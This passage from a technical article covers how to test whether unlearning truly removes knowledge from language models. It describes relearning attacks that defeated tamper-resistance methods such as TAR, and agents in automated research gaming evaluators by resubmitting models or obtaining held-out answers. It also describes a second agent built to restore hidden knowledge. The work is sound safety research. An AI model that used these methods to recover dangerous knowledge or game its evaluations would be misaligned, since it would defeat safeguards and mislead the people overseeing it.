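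The retraining test was mild, using about half a million tokens, less than 1% of what Shilov and colleagues needed to restore biology knowledge. Roland and colleagues used the same amount for every model size, so it was a smaller fraction of the original training for larger models. This probably explains part of why larger models appeared more resistant. Roland and colleagues expect that more retraining would recover some of the knowledge even from filtered models.

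Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that the evaluations measured next-token prediction, not performance on real tasks. Nobody has tested GRAM at the scale of the most capable models, and Anthropic has not used it in any Claude model. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

A GRAM model with a deleted module is a slightly impure reference because, in the experiments with realistic data, the shared weights also learned from about half of the batches of dual-use text. A very sensitive test might therefore correctly find traces of the subject. But Roland and colleagues could restore a subject gradually by turning its module up from zero to full strength, with no change in general performance. An experimenter could use this to measure how much knowledge a model has to show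 before a test detects it. A module that is switched off but still in the file is also a convenient example of hidden knowledge.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small networks called experts. The method trains chosen experts on the dangerous text, and trains the original experts on general text without the chosen ones. The original experts' dangerous knowledge is then supposed to decay. Because they started with that knowledge, the model can't serve as a reference until a separate test confirms the decay.

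### Copying a model into a fresh network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, made a model whose knowledge is almost perfectly hidden. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same probabilities as the English-only model on text in both languages, until the two nearly matched. For comparison, they trained a network with random starting weights to imitate the English-only model in the same way.

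A test that compared only the models' predictions on such text would have passed all three. But when Lee and colleagues trained them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the fresh network and the model that network had copied, which learned at about the same speed. They found a similar result with models meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. So matching the outputs of a model that never learned the knowledge, which many unlearning methods aim for, is not enough to show that the knowledge was removed.

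The experiment also suggests a way to remove knowledge. A developer can apply an ordinary unlearning method to a model, then train a new network to imitate the result (distillation). The new network doesn't inherit the original weights, so it can learn only what the unlearned model's outputs reveal. Lee and colleagues found that the distilled networks resisted relearning much better than the unlearned models, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data.

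The quality of the copy depends on the unlearned model. In the arithmetic experiment, the model unlearned with MaxEnt had 1.3% accuracy on multiplication and division and 80% on addition and subtraction. The model unlearned with RMU had 6.8% and 62%, and its copy was less resistant.

Training a fresh network is expensive. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed a method called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

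θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

where N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old model to replace. With α = 0 the model is unchanged, and with α = 1 and β = 1 it is a new random network. A larger α gives more resistance to relearning but requires more computing to repair the model. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model trained on filtered data with 60–80% of the computing, and only 0.01% of the training data needed labels.

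These figures come from the small language and arithmetic models. Lee and colleagues also tested UNDO on WMDP, using Gemma 2, a model with about 2 billion weights. The model became more resistant to relearning, but its MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods balanced resistance and general ability about as well. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

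The WMDP experiment also used α = 0.25 and β = 0. With these values, the formula only multiplies every weight by 0.75, which can be reversed by dividing by 0.75. The damage therefore erases no information, and any removal must have happened during the repair. Unlike a fresh network trained to imitate a well-unlearned model, a model produced by this version of UNDO is not a reasonable substitute for a never-trained reference.

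### Comparing a candidate with known models

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a method has removed the facts about Orrenby. The relearning test should retrain the unlearned model, a model that never had the facts, and a model known to hide them, all on the same text with the same settings. If the facts are gone, the unlearned model's accuracy on held-out facts should rise no faster than that of the model that never had them. The accuracy of the model known to hide the facts should rise well above both. If it doesn't, the retraining was too weak, and a pass by the unlearned model is very little evidence that the facts are gone.

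No model can have less knowledge of Orrenby than one never trained on it, so a candidate that relearns more slowly than the never-trained model has probably suffered general damage or become resistant to retraining. Rewarding ever slower relearning in the search would therefore be the same mistake as rewarding accuracy below chance.

Tests differ in which kinds of hiding they miss, so the experimenter should include some models that scramble the topic, some that block the answer and some that refuse to reply, and preferably one that imitates a never-trained model. A small set of models gives only a rough error rate. If a test catches 18 of 20 models known to hide the knowledge, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. With many candidates, some will differ from the reference by chance, so the experimenter should choose the statistical test in advance and correct for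 the number of comparisons, as Yu and colleagues did for K-Bench.

### Testing the metrics

Models known to have or lack the knowledge can also show which metrics are worth using. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna and colleagues compared 12 knowledge metrics using small Llama models and facts about 20 of TOFU's invented authors. They trained 30 models on the facts, using biographies, questions and paraphrases, and another 30 on similar text without the facts. A metric's faithfulness is the chance that it gives a higher knowledge score to a random model trained on the facts than to a random model trained without them, so a metric no better than chance would get 0.5.

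They also tested whether each metric's verdict held up when they changed an unlearned model. For relearning, they calculated

R = (rise in the never-trained model's score) / (rise in the unlearned model's score)

with a maximum of 1. A low R means that the metric had declared knowledge gone that came back unusually fast. A similar ratio falls below 1 when rounding the weights to 4 bits raises the score. This part used roughly 400 models from eight unlearning methods, after Dorna and colleagues had excluded those that were badly damaged or that the metric did not consider unlearned. The overall score combines all three results by harmonic means.

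| Metric | Faithfulness | Rounding | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact matches with the true answer | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio (right answer against a wrong one) | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference from the loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
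| Membership inference with Min-K++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Extraction strength did best overall. Word overlap is popular but ranked eighth of the 12 tests. Its faithfulness of 0.79 means that, with 30 models in each group, it put about 190 of the 900 possible pairs in the wrong order.

Only the faithfulness column is based on models whose state is known, and all 30 models with the facts had learned them in the ordinary way, so their knowledge was not hidden. A score of 0.95 therefore shows that a metric can distinguish open knowledge from ignorance, which is easier than distinguishing hidden knowledge from removed knowledge. The test would be much harder if it included models like the one Lee and colleagues trained to imitate ignorance. Before retraining, a metric that used only the models' predictions on the forgotten text should do little better than chance at telling such models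 from ones that lack the facts.

The relearning column needs careful interpretation because nobody knows how much knowledge the 400 unlearned models had kept. A metric can also look stable because it is insensitive to what a model knows. For example, the probability of a reworded answer has by far the best relearning result, 0.98, but it is the worst of the 12 metrics at separating models with the facts from those without.

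*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) repeated this kind of evaluation with 13 metrics on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that processes images and text. Two measures of word overlap ranked first and second, and the Min-K++ version of membership inference ranked last, as it had for Dorna and colleagues. The best metric seems to depend on the model and the task, so experimenters should check which metric is best in each new setting.

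Dorna and colleagues also ranked unlearning methods, and their results show how a reference model can check a score. Gradient Difference scored 0.97 for forgetting, while the model retrained without the data to be forgotten scored 0.31 and would have looked like a failure on that measure alone. The overall score also included usefulness and privacy, with privacy judged partly by comparison with the retrained model. On that score, the retrained model came first with 0.58, ahead of SimNPO with 0.53, and Gradient Difference fell to 0.009.

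### When most of the candidates hide the knowledge

Even when a test's error rates are known and fairly low, many of the methods that pass it may still hide the knowledge. Suppose a search has produced 1,000 high-scoring methods, of which 900 hide the knowledge and 100 remove it. A relearning test correctly fails 90% of the methods that hide it and wrongly fails 10% of the methods that remove it. Then 90 methods of each kind pass, so half of the methods that pass still hide the knowledge.

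In general, if h is the share of candidates that hide, m the share of hiders that the test misses, and f the share of removing methods that it wrongly fails, then

P(hides | passes) = h·m / [h·m + (1 − h)(1 − f)]

If only half of the candidates had hidden the knowledge, 10% of those that passed the same test would have been hiding it. This share depends as much on how many of the search's candidates hide the knowledge as on the quality of the test.

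A second test with the same error rates helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. It catches 81 of the 90 remaining methods that hide knowledge and wrongly fails 9 of the 90 that remove it. Of the 90 methods that pass both tests, 9 hide knowledge, or 10%. A third independent test would lower this to about 1%, but the three tests together would wrongly reject 27 of the 100 methods that really worked.

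The benefit shrinks quickly if the two tests tend to make mistakes on the same models. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The chance that both tests miss a hider is m² + ρ·m(1 − m). Replacing m with f gives the chance that both wrongly fail a removing method.

| Correlation of errors | Hiders that pass both | Removing methods that pass both | Share of survivors that hide |
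|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 81 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 29 | 83 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 86 | 37% |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 50% |

Adding the second test can increase the share of passing methods that hide knowledge rather than remove it. If it misses exactly the same hiding methods as the first test, but wrongly fails removing methods independently of the first, then 90 hiding methods and 81 removing methods pass both tests, and the share that hides rises to 53%.

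Tests that depend on the same part of the model's processing are likely to make correlated errors. RMU's scrambling can defeat reworded questions, letter scoring and linear probes, so passing all three may provide little more evidence than passing one. Retraining interferes with the scrambling itself, so combining it with one of these tests should give more independent evidence than adding another way of questioning the model.

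An experimenter can measure the correlation between the tests' errors by running both tests on the same known hiders. With 100 hiders and the error rates above, about one should pass both tests if the errors are independent, and five or six if the correlation is 0.5. With only 20 hiders, the expected numbers are 0.2 and 1.1, too close to tell apart. The known hiders also have to hide knowledge in ways similar to the methods that the search finds. If an automated researcher invents a new way of hiding knowledge, a test that caught 90% of the known hiders may catch far fewer of the models that use it, so the experimenter should add examples of each new form of hiding to the set and measure the error rates again.

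## Building the tests into the automated search

An experimenter can't afford to run every test on every method a search produces. Nor should every test count towards the score, because a search favours whatever passes the tests in its score, whether or not the knowledge is gone. The following procedure deals with both problems:

1. Decide who will have access to the model, and so whether it has to lose the knowledge or only stop showing it.
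2. Before the search starts, write down the claim and the results that would refute it.
3. Run cheap tests on every candidate.
4. Run relearning tests on a short list.
5. Test the finalists with a kind of test whose results have never influenced the search.
6. Repeat the finalists' unlearning and testing with new random seeds.
7. Record every attempt, including the failures.

### The claim and the failure rule

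A developer who plans to publish a model's weights needs a claim about what the weights contain, not only about the model's answers. For a model that has lost 1,000 independent facts about Orrenby, the claim could be that retraining on 500 of them does not bring back the other 500. The failure rule could then reject a method if, after the same retraining, its model scores more than 6 points above a never-trained model on those other facts. When both models are near guessing on four-option questions, chance alone can produce a gap of about 5.5 points with 500 questions and 12 points with 100, so a 6-point limit makes sense only with the larger set.

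The rule should apply to the highest accuracy reached at any point in any run, because someone who wants the knowledge back can retrain several times and keep the best result. That result may be luck, so the experimenter should use spare facts to confirm a failure. If retraining ruins the model's general ability, the run should count as inconclusive.

### Cheap tests and the short list

The tests that take little compute can include scoring by letter and by answer text, questions on closely related topics, and rounding to 4 bits. They should also include written answers, as a retest of TAR (the method that trains against simulated relearning) shows. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that a Llama 3 model's MMLU score fell from 65.7% to 55.0% after TAR, but its score on the math problems in GSM8K fell from 74.4% to 4.8%.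 A gate that used only MMLU would have missed the near-total loss on GSM8K. The model also answered more harmful requests after TAR, up from 22% to 32% on one test.

The format of the questions matters too. The first public TAR model scored about 25% on WMDP's biology questions in the standard format. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama 3's chat format and took the answer from the full reply, it scored more than 45%. TAR's developers found that their retain set contained much of the material the model was meant to forget. A new version trained on cleaned data did not have this weakness, but it often replied with nonsense to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

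If the experimenter fills the short list with the ten methods that score best on these tests, most of them may be methods that hide knowledge. It would be better to choose perhaps five by score and the other five at random from different kinds of method that passed the gates. A method that removes the knowledge but scores slightly worse would then have some chance of reaching the relearning tests.

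### Training a model to pass the relearning test

Once a relearning test affects the ranking, the search can improve its score in at least three ways: by finding a method that removes the knowledge, one that hides it from that particular kind of retraining, or one that makes retraining damage the model. TAR makes resistance to retraining an explicit goal, so its history shows what such a search might produce.

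Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start by scrambling the model's activations on the forget set, much as RMU does. They then train the model to minimise

λ₁ · mean over simulated attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

where attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attempt at relearning. For dangerous knowledge, L_TR is low when the attacked model's predictions on the forget text are as uncertain as possible. The simulated attacks last 64 steps, and the main training has 750 rounds.

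The table gives results for the biology version. The last column is an average over 26 kinds of retraining, most lasting 500 steps.

| Model | MMLU, other subjects | Biology before retraining | Biology after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Scrambling step alone | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| TAR without the scrambling step | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |

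After correction for guessing, RMU's model regained 88% of the original knowledge and TAR's regained only 22%. TAR's model was much more resistant to relearning, but it lost considerable general ability. The last row shows why resistance doesn't establish removal. Without the scrambling step, TAR's model openly showed about half of the original knowledge, and retraining it on dangerous biology lowered its score. A relearning test that used only final accuracy would have rated this model about as highly as the full version of TAR.

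Tamirisa and colleagues also report that when TAR keeps biology accuracy low after retraining, general accuracy is low too. They consider this acceptable because the attacker is responsible for keeping the model useful. That is reasonable if the goal is to hinder an attacker, but under the failure rule above, such runs would be inconclusive.

### What changed when others retested TAR

The first version of the TAR paper claimed that TAR resisted up to 5,000 steps of retraining, based on 28 kinds of attack. Qi and colleagues repeated three of those attacks with the original code, running each for 1,000 steps with five random seeds. The paper had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. These figures were within the range of the new results, but the most successful of the five runs for each attack reached more than 60%.

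Tamirisa and colleagues then found a bug in their first release that had overridden the random seeds, so the tests only used data orders that had also occurred during TAR's training. After they fixed it, resistance was consistent at 500 steps but varied with the order of the data at 1,000, so part of the original result had depended on that order. In the revised paper, they claim resistance to "hundreds of steps".

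Recovery became more reliable when Qi and colleagues made other small changes, using standard training software and a different training schedule. Retraining on general biology text from the retain set also largely restored WMDP accuracy, which suggests that the knowledge had been in the weights throughout. They found that some of TAR's resistance came from extremely large gradients in the first few steps of retraining, and they suspect these gradients made the updates damage the model. New facts or questions wouldn't expose that mechanism, because it acts on the retraining itself.

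Tamirisa and colleagues had also patched a weakness during development. One kind of attack, which retrained the model on harmless text and then on the forget set, restored biology accuracy to 58.7%. After they added a short version of this attack to TAR's training, the full version restored accuracy to only 29.7%. Average accuracy over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. If that average weights each attack equally, accuracy after the 24 attacks of other kinds fell by about 8 points, so the patch helped against them too, but less than a third as much as against its target.

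*Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) argues that the attacker simulated in training limits how robust the trained model can be, and that such models often fail against attacks that were not used in training. A search that keeps responding to failed relearning tests would have much the same problem, because the relearning test takes the place of the simulated attacker.

### Longer retraining

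An experimenter can also set too small a budget for the relearning test. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen defences against harmful fine-tuning and concluded that each assumes a limited attacker. They tested six of the defences, not including TAR, on four models with three learning rates. They trained for 3,375 steps and saved 21 copies of the model along the way. A judge model rated each copy's replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1.

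In all 72 runs, the defended model ended more harmful than it started, by an average of 0.372. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended model reached 0.528. One defence kept a Zephyr model's score below 0.07 throughout, but that model started with much lower general ability (0.425 compared with 0.664). Each run used only one seed.

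Most of these defences train a model to refuse, and their designers didn't claim to remove knowledge, so the results show little about removal. The only unlearning method tested targeted harmful replies, not WMDP biology. But the study shows that resistance at one training budget is poor evidence of resistance at a larger one. An experimenter can check this by doubling the number of steps and seeing whether accuracy rises again. *TamperTest* offers a framework for following a model throughout fine-tuning.

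### A different kind of test in reserve

The final check should use a kind of test that the search has not optimised against. A method that passes relearning tests by making retraining damage the model will probably pass them with new facts too. Tests that restore particular neurons or remove an internal direction involve no retraining, so this defence wouldn't affect them. If the search's score includes retraining, they would therefore be a good final check, as long as they have already exposed hidden knowledge in known examples.

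There is a practical reason too. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete standard for open models, because people can manipulate prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) argues that defences such as TAR are vulnerable to simple attacks. Barez and colleagues argue more generally that focusing too much on some measures can lead people to neglect other ways unlearning fails.

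The experimenter can hide the reserve test's results from an automated researcher, but not the fact that such tests exist, because an agent that surveys the literature will read about restoring neurons. Hidden results can still influence the search if the experimenter changes the agents' instructions because a finalist failed the reserve test.

### How each use of a reserve test weakens it

A test set gives an unbiased estimate of a model's accuracy if nobody chose the model with that set's help. Each result that influences the search weakens this guarantee. Suppose the evaluator returns b pass-or-fail results. There are at most 2^b possible sequences of results, so the search can end with at most 2^b different models, apart from its own random choices. For the measured accuracy to be close to the true accuracy whichever model wins, the margin has to cover all of them. With n independent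 questions and an error probability of δ, a margin that is always large enough is

ε = √[(b · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

For 1,000 questions and δ = 5%, the margin is 3.9 points before any results are returned to the search, 7.0 points after ten pass-or-fail results and 19.0 after a hundred. These are worst cases, and an ordinary search would exploit the results much less efficiently. An exact score out of 1,000 has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry about as much information as ten pass-or-fail results. Ten exact scores could therefore widen the margin about as much as a hundred pass-or-fail results, which is a good reason for the evaluator to return only "pass" or "fail".

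New questions of the same kind restore the lost accuracy, but they don't help if the test has a blind spot. Suppose it misses 10% of the methods that hide knowledge, and each time one fails, the experimenter submits another method that also hides it. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9^k

after k submissions. This is 41% for five submissions and 65% for ten. Replacing the questions every time leaves these figures unchanged. The experimenter should therefore limit the number of finalists in advance, report how many took the reserve test, and find a different kind of test if the search has to continue.

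### New seeds and a complete record

Random seeds affect both the unlearning and the attempt to reverse it. The search should rerun each finalist from the original model with new seeds, then run the relearning tests on each resulting model. Averaging the forget and retain scores of the new runs removes the advantage of a lucky first result. For relearning, the highest recovery across runs matters more than the average.

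Qi and colleagues found this with RepNoise as well as TAR. The original evaluation of RepNoise always presented the retraining data in the same order. Qi's team shuffled the data and ran the attack five times at each learning rate. At two of the rates, the worst run made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

A few failed attacks are weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each run, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. After three failures, p could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. It takes 29 failures in a row to show that p is below about 10%. Three seeds are therefore enough to screen ten finalists, but the winner needs to be tested on many more.

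The record should contain the code, description, seeds and scores of every attempt, including crashed runs and abandoned ideas. Readers need the number of attempts to estimate how much luck contributed to the best score. The record also shows whether an agent repeatedly submitted the same model in the hope of a better score, which was the most common form of cheating Chen and colleagues found.

### Which safeguards carry over

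Chen and colleagues' study used a separate evaluator, isolated test data, advance descriptions and code review, all of which would work equally well here. A monitor's approval applied only to the exact code it had read, so an agent that edited its code needed a new approval before the evaluator would score the method.

For unlearning, the monitor should also check that a method doesn't train on the test questions or on the facts reserved for relearning tests. The description should specify whether the method is meant to remove knowledge or suppress it, and include a prediction of how the model will respond to retraining. The reviewer can also reject methods that obviously leave the old weights recoverable, such as one that adds a removable patch to an unchanged model or multiplies every weight by the same number.

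However, the agent may describe a method honestly but misunderstand its effect, so none of these safeguards detects when such a method hides knowledge instead of removing it. Only tests of the resulting model can show whether the knowledge is still there.

Removing the agents' shared forum seemed to lower the team's score in Chen and colleagues' study, although each condition was run only once. But a forum would also spread any trick for passing a relearning test, so only the experimenter should see the reserve test's results. The agents can still share scores on the tests that take little compute.

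### What the procedure costs

Suppose each of 150 candidates takes half an hour to train on one GPU. Ten finalists then go through six tests, with three seeds for each test and half an hour per run. The same tests also have to run on three known models: one that never had the knowledge, one in which it is hidden, and the original.

| Stage | Calculation | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Training the candidates | 150 × 0.5 | 75 |
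| Five minutes of cheap tests on each | 150 × 5/60 | 12.5 |
| Unlearning the finalists again with two new seeds | 10 × 2 × 0.5 | 10 |
| Testing the finalists | 10 × 6 × 3 × 0.5 | 90 |
| Testing the three known models | 3 × 6 × 3 × 0.5 | 27 |
| Total | | 214.5 |

Testing the finalists takes more GPU time than training all 150 candidates, but it is still modest compared with the 1,350 GPU-hours needed to run all six tests with three seeds on every candidate. One short relearning run on each candidate would take 75 GPU-hours in total, which may be worthwhile because the short list would no longer depend only on the quick scores. The search would then be optimising against that run, so the later tests would have to differ from it.

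Half an hour of retraining is short compared with the 10,000-step runs on the models trained without dual-use biology, which took about 34 GPU-hours each. Three such runs on the winner alone would take 102 GPU-hours, more than all the tests on the ten finalists. But the forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that one 10,000-step run cost about $200, which an attacker could easily afford. Its author knew of no rigorous study of how the cost of undoing safeguards grows with model size.

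### A second agent that looks for leftover knowledge

A fixed set of tests covers only the recovery methods the experimenter thought of in advance, so a second agent could search for others. Given the unlearned weights and the facts set aside for retraining, it would try to raise accuracy on held-out facts that only the evaluator can read. Automated researchers have done well on tasks like this, where they have a clear score to improve. If the agent's procedure raised the unlearned model's accuracy much more than a never-trained model's, that would be strong evidence of hidden knowledge.

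The agent could also mistake luck for recovered knowledge. With 200 held-out questions, the best of 150 independent attempts on a model that is only guessing would score about 8 points above chance. The evaluator should therefore confirm any apparent recovery on a second group of facts not used in the agent's search. The agent also needs the same monitoring as the first agent, because it could raise its score by obtaining the held-out answers and training the model on them.

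If the second agent finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how often the agent has found knowledge in models known to hide it. The agent may also miss the same things as the agent that designed the method, particularly if both use the same language model and read the same papers. Using a different model, or asking a human specialist to try, would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

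The experimenter also has to decide whether to share the second agent's findings with the first. Sharing them may produce better methods, but it creates a loop much like TAR's training, in which the defence improves mainly against the attacks used in training, and the second agent can no longer serve as an independent check. Dangerous knowledge adds another problem, because a successful second agent produces a model with the knowledge restored and a record of how to restore it. The experimenter can reduce the danger by developing the second agent on invented facts, and should isolate any later work on hazardous subjects and delete the restored models.

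### Wording the result

Qi and colleagues suggest that developers state exactly which attacks their claims cover, and they cite the ratings for safes as a model. A TL-15 rating means only that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Developers can likewise claim that specific tests did not recover the unlearned knowledge within a specific budget.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
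|---|---|---|
| Chance accuracy on WMDP | "The model scores near chance on this test" | "The model has lost the knowledge" |
| No answers from reworded questions | "These prompts did not recover the facts" | "No prompt can recover them" |
| Low held-out accuracy after retraining, with general ability intact | "Not recovered within this budget by these tests" | "Safe against anyone who has the weights" |
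| Low held-out accuracy after retraining, with general ability gone | "Inconclusive" | "Not recovered" |
| Same relearning curve as a never-trained model | "No detectable difference from a model that never had the facts, under these settings" | "Nothing remains in the weights" |
| Confirmed recovery in one run out of eighteen | "Some of the knowledge remained" | "Robust on average" |

The report should give the retraining settings, the number of seeds and the number of methods the search tried. For Orrenby, it might read: "We retrained the model on 500 facts for up to 2,000 steps, using two kinds of text, three learning rates and three seeds for each combination. Accuracy on 500 other facts never rose more than 6 points above that of a model that had never learned them, and general accuracy stayed within 2 points of its starting value. The search tried 150 methods, and this was the second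 finalist we put through the reserve test, after the first failed."
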